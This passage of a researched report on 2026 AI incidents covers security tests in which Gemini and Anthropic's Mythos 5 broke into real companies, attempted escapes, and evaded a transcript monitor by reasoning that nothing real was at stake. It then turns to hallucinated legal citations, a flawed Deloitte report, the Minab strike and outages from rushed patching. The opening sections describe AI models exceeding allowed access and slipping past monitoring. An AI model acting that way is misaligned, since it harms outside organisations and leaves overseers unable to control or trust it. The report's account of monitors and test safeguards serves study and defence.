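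Google's three cases happened in May 2026, and the company confirmed them on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Sabin writes that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and that it stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information. If these accounts are right, the testers' mistakes were similar to those in Anthropic's worst cases but did much less damage because Gemini stopped sooner.

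In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the break-ins quiet for months. Irregular says it notified the AI companies in late July. If Google first learned of the break-ins then, it waited about seven weeks to confirm them publicly. Google says it contacted the affected organisations, but Sabin's report doesn't give the date.

Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini cases involved the same security issues as the incidents at other AI companies. The companies had hired an outside specialist partly to make testing more independent, but because they used the same one, they were exposed to the same mistakes. This was a shared risk, like a flaw in OpenClaw's code, rather than a cascading failure.

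### What the companies changed, and who has checked

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and to make sure the exercise can be solved. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. Prompts must now state what is out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a description of the setup, which may be wrong. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

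The replays suggest that the new wording will help, but less than a sealed network. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the listed systems immediately before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that step, it stopped only 40% of the time. The original run was far longer, with more than 1,800 actions.

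One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. The exact rates mean little, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour and the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested.

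Google said Irregular had changed its testing processes, and Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in tests of unreleased models. METR (2026) reported in August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

Most of the detailed evidence about the Claude cases comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models, although it published conclusions less favourable to them than those in its first account. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four cases for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. METR had much less access for an October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"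 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe that review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but they say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

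## Acting on AI output without checking it: court filings, a government report and the Minab strike

In the security tests, AI models broke into outside systems themselves, but a court decision invented by a chatbot causes harm only when a person passes it to somebody who relies on it. Several people usually read a brief or report before anyone acts on it, so they have more chances to catch the mistake than Lemkin or Crane had. Court records show in unusual detail how every reader can miss it.

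### Invented court decisions

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, which readers can look up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers had only a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, the plaintiff's lawyers at first defended them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

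In June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" he wrote (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Castel found that the lawyers had gone beyond their initial carelessness and acted in bad faith, largely because they defended the citations instead of withdrawing them.

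Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best count of such cases, which he began collecting in April 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two-thirds are from the United States, judging by an October count from the legal technology company Vaquill.

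The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. The latest figures will probably rise, though. The list grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, more than its total for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be from earlier quarters.

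The errors are also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which a federal appeals court observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but finding a false statement about a real case requires reading the decision. Some of the decline may therefore be a shift towards errors that courts are less likely to notice.

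Documented cases are rare compared with the number of lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates one per 41,000 US cases since January 2023, but says the true rate is almost certainly higher because some false citations go unnoticed.

### Who files them, and what courts do about it

Most US cases of invented citations in Charlotin's data up to October 2025 involved people who represented themselves. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counted 160 of these, against 114 involving lawyers. Of the 129 law firms and government offices in the lawyers' cases, half were solo practices and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Small and solo practices make up much of the American legal profession, so these figures don't show that small firms are more careless. But Pfefferkorn plausibly suggests that lawyers with heavy caseloads and little support are the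 most tempted to use the tools and have the least time to check the output.

Paying for a specialist tool did not remove the risk. Among the tools Pfefferkorn could identify, ChatGPT was the most common, followed by AI products from Westlaw, a major legal research company. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools made for legal research. The tools it tested are now at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

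In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). News emerged the next month that a Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor, unusually senior for an offender, had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search (quoted by guestposter in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026). If so, she may not have intended to use AI.

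Penalties vary widely. One federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay the other side's costs, up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that another judge removed the lawyers on both sides after discovering that both had used AI.

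In the oddest case, described in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, so he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. His firm had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm. He evidently knew that AI tools invent things, but he did not open the decisions even after someone had told him that something was wrong.

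### How *Bryant v. State* reached a judge's ruling

Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence in Georgia for chasing and fatally shooting a motorist, Kenneth Herring, in 2019. She asked for a new trial, arguing that her first lawyer had defended her badly. Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor who had practised for 22 years, used AI software to draft the state's reply. One of the decisions she cited, *Bryant v. State*, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004), appears not to exist, although the citation looks like any other for a Georgia appeals case. Leslie later admitted that she had not checked the software's output.

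In many US state courts, judges commonly ask a lawyer to draft the order they will sign, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes. Leslie drafted the order in this case, again with AI. Her version had 37 pages and the order Judge Jewel Scott signed in September 2025 had 33, according to Law&Crime, so somebody probably edited it. The signed order still cited *Bryant*. Payne's appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, had every reason to look for faults in the order, but he told the Georgia Supreme Court that he had not noticed the false citations.

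The Supreme Court did notice, and at a hearing in March 2026 Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist and misused at least five others. She replied that she did not believe those citations had been in her draft. Two days later the court sent her a list of nine bad citations.

The order cited *Bryant*, but it was not among the nine. It surfaced only when Leslie rechecked her own filings and reported twelve more bad citations. FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, a copy of the court's opinion, records that she described *Bryant* as a case that did not support her point. The justices then found that the case did not seem to exist. They also found another misused decision that neither they nor Leslie had listed before. Even people looking specifically for false citations needed more than one attempt to find them all.

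The opinion does not say why Scott signed the order. The most likely explanation is that a judge who receives a draft from an experienced prosecutor assumes the prosecutor has read the cases, and a defence lawyer who receives a signed order assumes the judge has read them. *Bryant* would then have seemed more trustworthy at each step, although nobody had looked it up.

Suppose each of four readers has an 80% chance of catching a false citation by checking it independently. The citation would get past all four once in 625 times. If the first reader checks and the other three trust the first, it gets through one time in five. In Payne's case the first reader, Leslie, trusted the software, so extra readers added very little protection until the case reached a court that checked for itself.

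Peterson said that lawyers who cite false cases do relatively little harm "so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice*, 2026). In May 2026 his court threw out Scott's order and told her to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. Two justices objected to admonishing the office, writing that its head had to be able to rely on her staff, had apologised and had already disciplined Leslie. They have a point, since managers can't repeat all their employees' work, but a manager can check a few citations from each brief.

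Payne had nothing to do with the mistake, but she now has to wait for a second ruling. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026), Fleischman says his client will spend "more time in prison because of it". This is true only if she wins. If she loses, she and Herring's family will still have waited longer for an answer.

### Other false citations in judges' orders

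Georgia's judges had a warning more than two months before Scott signed the order. In June 2025, the state's Court of Appeals decided *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in which the trial judge's order relied on two fictitious decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted that order. The appeals court threw it out and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed, according to FMG Law. A year later, the same court found hallucinated authority in another order that a lawyer had drafted, and called the practice "regrettable" (Berman, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026). In October 2026, judges in one Georgia county began requiring people to disclose when they had used AI in a filing (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court*, 2026).

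In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and cited statements from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was published by mistake without his chambers' usual review.

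The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a federal appeals decision that does not exist. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned that citation the same month. Wingate called the inaccuracies "clerical". In October 2026 the appeals court threw out his later, longer-lasting injunction and gave the case to another judge. The fabrications were not its only reason, because it also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent. The people challenging the law lost their protection, at least for the time being, and the appeals court never decided whether the law was constitutional.

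Wingate's correction failed in much the same way as the one that removed only the quotation marks. Both the judge and the lawyer seem to have assumed the reported errors were the only ones. A text that contains several fabrications from the same tool probably contains others, so somebody has to check all of it again.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report on the computer systems that automatically penalise people on welfare. The department had commissioned it from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He alerted the press after finding up to 20 errors, including references to research that did not exist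 and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

According to the Associated Press, the department said Deloitte had confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In October the department issued a corrected version, which left out the invented quotation and the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. Deloitte told the news agency that the matter "has been resolved directly with the client", and did not answer when asked whether AI had generated the errors. AI almost certainly had, since the errors are typical of AI and Deloitte had used a tool that produces them.

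The department also said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. If that is accurate, the conclusions had not depended on the references Deloitte deleted, and readers who took those references as evidence had been misled. Rudge said that the report had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy". He thought the invented quotation was more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law.

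Deloitte and the department could both have found the errors before publication. The person who found them happened to know the supposed author of a book that does not exist. If the report had attributed the book to a stranger, the false reference might have stayed in it indefinitely.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 120 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but in March *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had found the US military fired the missile, and described the cause as a "targeting error".

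The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong, but the evidence about AI is much weaker and comes mostly from unnamed officials. It concerns Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff select and process targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

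In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. That headline goes well beyond the reporting, because the officials named AI as one of several factors and the Pentagon had published nothing. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, also names Maven alongside outdated data and satellite images. *Обо всем знали* (ИноСМИ, 2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Pentagon had heard before the strike that its data were inaccurate, and that an analyst's comment went unheeded.

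Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can correctly display a record that is years out of date and its users can trust that record too much. The Amazon engineer had a similar problem with advice drawn from an outdated wiki, though on a vastly smaller scale.

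Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. But a person making the final decision can still rely too much on AI. Scott made the final decision in Payne's case, and it still contained *Bryant*.

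Nobody has publicly established whether Maven suggested the school as a target, ranked it or merely stored an entry that people had made earlier. It is also unclear whether those who approved the strike saw the analyst's comment, or whether they would have looked for newer images without Maven. If Maven only passed on an old entry, AI may have made little difference. In 1999, before Maven existed, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA misidentified the building and military databases failed to show where the embassy was. But if officers skipped a check because they thought the software had already done it, Minab would be the deadliest case of overreliance described here.

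The Pentagon's findings should settle some of this. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members but delayed a standard intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek.

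### Time to check, and who bears the harm

Leslie could have found the problem in an afternoon. She and the Supreme Court identified 21 bad citations between them, counting only the court's first list, and looking those up at five minutes each takes less than two hours. Nonprofits such as the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offer free tools for this. Checking whether a real decision supports an argument takes longer, but a lawyer who relies on a decision should read it anyway. Deloitte had more footnotes to check, but it also had a large staff and a fee that should have covered the work.

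Military staff could have checked fixed targets before the war, since a school does not move and the United States had some choice about when the war began. If the reports of an earlier warning are right, somebody had already done part of that work. Checking every target would have cost far more than looking up a court decision, because there were many of them and the work required new satellite images and experienced analysts. Once the strikes began, hitting a thousand targets in 24 hours meant one every 86 seconds on average, which left no time to study each building. That shortage of time was at least partly the result of how many targets commanders chose to strike at once.

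Leslie lost six months of practice before one court, and Payne may lose months or years. Deloitte gave back part of its fee, but people on welfare would have borne the consequences if the department had acted on a false statement of the law. In Minab, the people who died had no part in the decision and no way to question the data. Courts could throw out their orders and the department could republish its report, but nobody could undo the strike.

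The court cases give some reason to doubt that people check carefully when they stand to suffer from their own mistakes. People who represent themselves file most of the false citations, even though they have more to lose from one than a lawyer does, since the case is their own. Many of them probably don't know how to look up a decision, or that a chatbot might invent one.

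## The November 2026 outages and the rush to fix flaws found by AI

By the autumn of 2026, the people who maintain large computer systems were complaining that they had too little time, much as nobody had time to study each target once the strikes on Iran had begun. AI models were finding security flaws faster than staff could test the fixes. Between November 12 and 17, failures disrupted Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence from foreign communications.

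Nobody has shown that an AI system made a bad decision or gave bad advice in any of these cases, although many people blamed AI. The best-supported link is indirect. According to the US director of national intelligence, the NSA's network failed because of work to fix flaws that AI had helped to find. Weaker evidence suggests that the bank's outage had a similar cause. Microsoft and the air traffic authorities have since explained their outages in detail, and neither explanation involves AI.

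### Microsoft 365, November 12

In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the email service in its Microsoft 365 package of online office software. The update contained a latent defect. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, describes the company's preliminary report. The update passed its load tests, which check how a system copes with heavy use, and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under enough load, however, the defect made parts of a Windows process wait for one another, which used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding.

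The load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect is worse on newer machines with more cores. The choice is understandable, since engineers would normally expect a weak machine to fail first, but Microsoft could have tested more thoroughly on the hardware it was going to use. Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw on a small test inbox had a similar gap.

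Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (final version, November 20, 2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had shifted onto the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers would normally have handled all three at once. The preliminary report had put the reduction in capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. The final report replaces that version, so planned maintenance is probably the correct explanation for the reduction.

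When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then failed for the same reason. The outage reached its worst point within two hours, when more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a bad change helped little because the defective update was months old. Servers that came back online failed again under the backlog of traffic, and the company's automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Engineers eventually wrote a new update that restored the earlier Windows code. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on November 12 and lasted almost exactly 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

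Deutscher (2026) writes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. That figure is probably closer to the service's total number of users. The severity varied by region, time and method of connection, and some people had partial access.

AI is not known to have helped cause this outage, though Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that went down. Nothing in Constantin's account or the summary of Microsoft's final report suggests that the July update fixed a flaw found by AI, though it could conceivably have done so.

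### How rerouting can stop nearly every server

An invented example shows how a modest loss of capacity can bring down almost a whole system. Suppose 100 servers each run at 80% of capacity, together doing the work of 80 fully occupied servers. If 14 go out of service, the remaining 86 must share the same work, and each runs at 80 ÷ 86, or 93%, of capacity, which healthy servers can manage.

Now suppose a defect stops any server that goes above 90%. At 93%, one server soon fails and the load on the other 85 rises to 94%. The next failure raises it to 95%, and each later one raises it further. Rerouting is a sensible response to a single broken server, because the others usually have room for its share. Here none of them has room, so rerouting spreads the failure. The servers are tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, and they could all fail before an engineer works out what is happening.

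The collapse also has a sharp threshold. With the 90% limit, the system needs at least 89 of its 100 servers to carry the load, so it can lose 11 without visible harm, but losing a twelfth brings it down. Without the defect, it could lose 20. The defect has therefore removed nearly half of the safety margin, and nobody would notice while all the servers were working.

The same arithmetic is consistent with Microsoft's claim that the defect and the other conditions were all needed. If 10 of the 80 servers' worth of work came from Teams, then without that traffic the 86 servers would have run at 70 ÷ 86, or 81%. Without the maintenance, all 100 servers would have run at 80%. Both figures are well below the limit, so removing either condition would have prevented the collapse.

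Recovery is difficult for the same reason. If engineers restart 20 servers while everyone is trying to reconnect, each server faces four times as much work as it can handle. The engineers have to turn most users away until enough servers are running, or remove the defect. Refusing only about 3% of the traffic at the start would have kept the system up for everyone else, because the 86 servers could safely do 77.4 servers' worth of work. An automatic system will not do this unless somebody has designed it to, and a company may hesitate to build something that refuses paying customers.

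### Air traffic control, November 13

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. Radar and communications signals had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct planes at high altitude. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 11, 2001 attacks. According to Deutscher, more than 12,000 flights were cancelled.

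FAA administrator Bryan Bedford explained the cause to a House committee on December 1. On October 21, technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. When they returned on November 13, the router still had trouble because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line, but a technician "ultimately forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread through the network.

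At Microsoft, users' ordinary traffic had overwhelmed a shrinking number of servers. At the FAA, the fault itself created the excess traffic, as the new router sent thousands of connection attempts that overloaded older parts of the system. Controllers reported trouble on their backup lines as well as their primary ones. A backup line protects well against a cut cable, but much less against excess traffic that can reach both lines.

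The companies involved disagree about what went wrong. According to *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA's telecommunications contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by converting a circuit from copper to fibre. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change its software. Antonio Neri, chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had already said that the device was not a router, that it worked as L3Harris had configured it, and that L3Harris had switched on a feature it didn't need, multicasting, which sends the same data to many destinations at once.

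These accounts could all be true. Two devices might be incompatible only when an unnecessary feature is on, and the incompatibility might do no harm until somebody forces a connection over a bad line. But each speaker puts most of the fault on someone else, so an independent investigation would be worthwhile.

On Bedford's account, the decision to continue was careless. The October attempt had failed, the device was having trouble again, and another router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. These warnings were at least as clear as the one Knight Capital received in October 2011. Still, the technician may have had no reason to expect that one device in a remote town could disrupt flights across the country. Bedford said he was surprised by it himself. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, which probably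 made this one seem routine.

FAA representatives maintain that AI had nothing to do with the outage, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*. That would also rule out the agency's own new AI system. Bedford's testimony supports the denial, since it describes events in which AI played no part. The technicians were installing the router as part of a long-running effort to replace old equipment, not as a hurried security fix.

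### The PHP flaws and the growing number of fixes

On October 21, 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had played a key role in finding the problem, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026). *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling it "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

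The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password, then steal or alter its data or use it to attack other systems. The Associated Press's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that the FBI advised operators to take their websites offline if they could not update them immediately. James Sullivan, who studies cybersecurity at the Royal United Services Institute in London, called this good practice. He found it "staggering" that some of the flaws were more than ten years old.

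Here AI did what its users wanted. No human had fixed the flaws in a decade, and criminals might otherwise have found them first. But the discovery gave thousands of organisations the same urgent job at once, and many already had a backlog.

Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Finding flaws may have become quick and inexpensive, but fixing them still took many people at Bank of America. The bank said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, according to a CNBC report cited in *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026).

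As with Amazon's engineers, more changes can mean more failures even at the same error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one such failure is then about 16% with 170 fixes and about 75% with 1,400. The real increase is harder to estimate because Microsoft's fixes cover many products, no customer uses them all, and customers install many of them together as one package. The example also leaves out any loss of care per fix, which would make failures more likely.

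### The NSA's network, November 17

NSANet is the internal network on which National Security Agency (NSA) employees share classified information. On November 17, an unnamed defence official told the Associated Press that it was offline (Tucker and Toropin 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). In a statement that day, the NSA acknowledged a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important capabilities still worked. The statement did not mention software fixes (patches) or AI.

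Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, first told CNBC that the recent disruptions were a side effect of many organisations patching and upgrading old systems at once. Later that week he linked the NSA outage to PHP. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes this explanation to multiple sources as well as Clayton. The network appeared to be working again by November 20, according to people quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

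Clayton's account is fairly strong evidence, because the director of national intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies and should be able to find out what happened. It also fits the NSA's statement, since patching is a kind of maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI helped find the flaws that the agency was fixing. There is no evidence that AI wrote the NSA's patch, recommended how to install it or operated the network.

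It is much less clear whether the NSA rushed. The agency described the maintenance as scheduled, and the outage came 27 days after the PHP emergency began, which may have been plenty of time to test the change. Outsiders normally can't reach a classified internal network, so the NSA probably had less reason to hurry there than the owner of a public website did. But the network may have been near the end of a long queue, and staff may have rushed the work when they reached it. The agency hasn't explained what it tested beforehand, and it may never do so.

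### JPMorgan Chase and the other banks, November 16

On Monday, November 16, thousands of customers at several large US banks had trouble using their online accounts or sending money through Zelle, a payment service that many banks share. A JPMorgan spokesman attributed the trouble to "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment the bank runs itself. He said that it was unrelated to hacking, and that other banks had slow transactions only when dealing with JPMorgan.

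Accounts conflict on how many banks had outages. Forlini reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan all had outages that week, and Tangermann writes that almost every major bank was reeling. But *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services, and that U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected. Zelle's operator said its network was fully working.

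The narrower account is probably more accurate. A customer of another bank whose payment to a JPMorgan account fails will naturally report a problem with their own bank, and a website that counts complaints would then show several banks having problems. If so, a fault at one bank disrupted its payments with other banks, but the other banks kept working.

Others have blamed patches. A spokesperson for the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same, according to three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Stanciuc relays an account in which AI models that banks and agencies use on their own systems found the flaws, and the fixes temporarily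 overwhelmed those systems.

These confirmations may not be independent. Warner is a member of Congress, and his office may have been repeating what the executives and the NSA had told members. The Sun's sources were describing those same conversations. If the executives were mistaken, or were speaking about the industry in general rather than that Monday's fault, both reports would be wrong. Warner was more cautious than his spokesperson, and said that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents".

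JPMorgan's statement does not settle the question either, because a bug in a bank's equipment could have arrived with a security patch or been there for years. The bank could fairly easily clear this up by saying when the bug entered its system and why it made the change that introduced it. Until it does, a patch for a flaw found by AI is a plausible but unproven cause of the JPMorgan outage.

Bank of America was patching on an enormous scale, yet its own services kept running, according to Bussewitz and Sweet. One bank proves little, but its case suggests that heavy patching doesn't always lead to outages. Perhaps the 4,000 people working on it were enough to do the job carefully.

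### Blaming AI for the wrong outages

Some people blamed AI before any organisation had published a full explanation. On November 16 the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, repeated on Fox News a claim by "one guy in the tech industry" that AI was responsible. According to Tangermann, the contact's theory was that software not built to work as fast as AI had caused a ripple effect. This is vague, but it suggests overloaded systems more than malicious machines. The next day, Fortune ran a headline saying the White House was starting to admit that people's bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The day after that, it published Forlini's article, which describes people breaking things while fixing flaws that AI had found.

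A milder mistake was to blame every outage on patches. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (Reuters, 2026) links disruptions in work, banking and travel to efforts to patch flaws in the age of AI. Clayton's remarks to CNBC also covered the whole series of outages. Both accounts came before Microsoft's final report and Bedford's testimony, and neither fits them very well. Microsoft's defect came from an update installed months earlier, and the FAA was replacing a router. Clayton was partly right about the FAA because he mentioned upgrades as well as patches, but upgrading telephone-era wiring has nothing to do with flaws found by AI.

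Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said at the time that the outages were distinct and had different causes. That account has held up better. Separate faults can have a common background cause, such as overworked staff, but nobody has produced evidence that one lay behind all four.

People are quick to connect failures that happen close together, and news coverage adds to the effect. United Airlines also had an outage on the Monday, which took some pilots' applications offline for 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights. It might have drawn little attention in a quieter month. Apple's App Store and music service went down on the Tuesday after an internal update, and some users reported trouble with Gmail. Skinner and Miller, in *NSA Down*, wrote that day that no evidence tied the incidents together.

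The FAA's technicians first failed to install their router on October 21, the day that governments took websites offline over PHP. No source reports any connection between the two events, and the router was part of an older programme of work. The shared date could mislead people into thinking that the emergency distracted the technicians or forced the installation.

The people explaining the outages also had reasons to prefer some explanations. For officials, saying that systems were being fixed is more reassuring than reporting an attack, and for a company it sounds better than admitting to an ordinary bug. President Trump called the air traffic system "ancient", and his transportation secretary raised a request for money to replace it to $50 billion, nearly double the previous amount. The system is old, but the failure began when someone installed a new part. These motives don't make the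 explanations false, but they are a good reason to rely more on Microsoft's detailed account of its servers than on general remarks about the country's technology.

Misplaced blame can also hide carelessness. If the public had accepted that AI grounded the flights, fewer people would have asked why a technician continued after an installation failed. After its Kiro outage, Amazon was accused of the reverse, blaming an engineer to protect its AI tool. In both cases, the useful evidence is a record of who made which change and why.

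### Patching quickly or testing first

Administrators face a dilemma, even if it explains only one or two of November's outages. An unpatched flaw leaves a system open to attackers, who also have AI tools, but a poorly tested patch may break the system.

The argument for fixing flaws quickly is that once a flaw becomes public, attackers know where to look, and each day spent testing a fix is another day in which they can get in. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about "the theoretical risk of a breach" was causing a rush to eliminate flaws. On the same Monday as JPMorgan's outage, however, hackers planted malicious code on websites used by as many as 178 organisations, according to Skinner and Miller. An outage is obvious and usually ends within a day or two, whereas a break-in can go unnoticed for months, as several did in Anthropic's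 security tests, and stolen data cannot be recovered.

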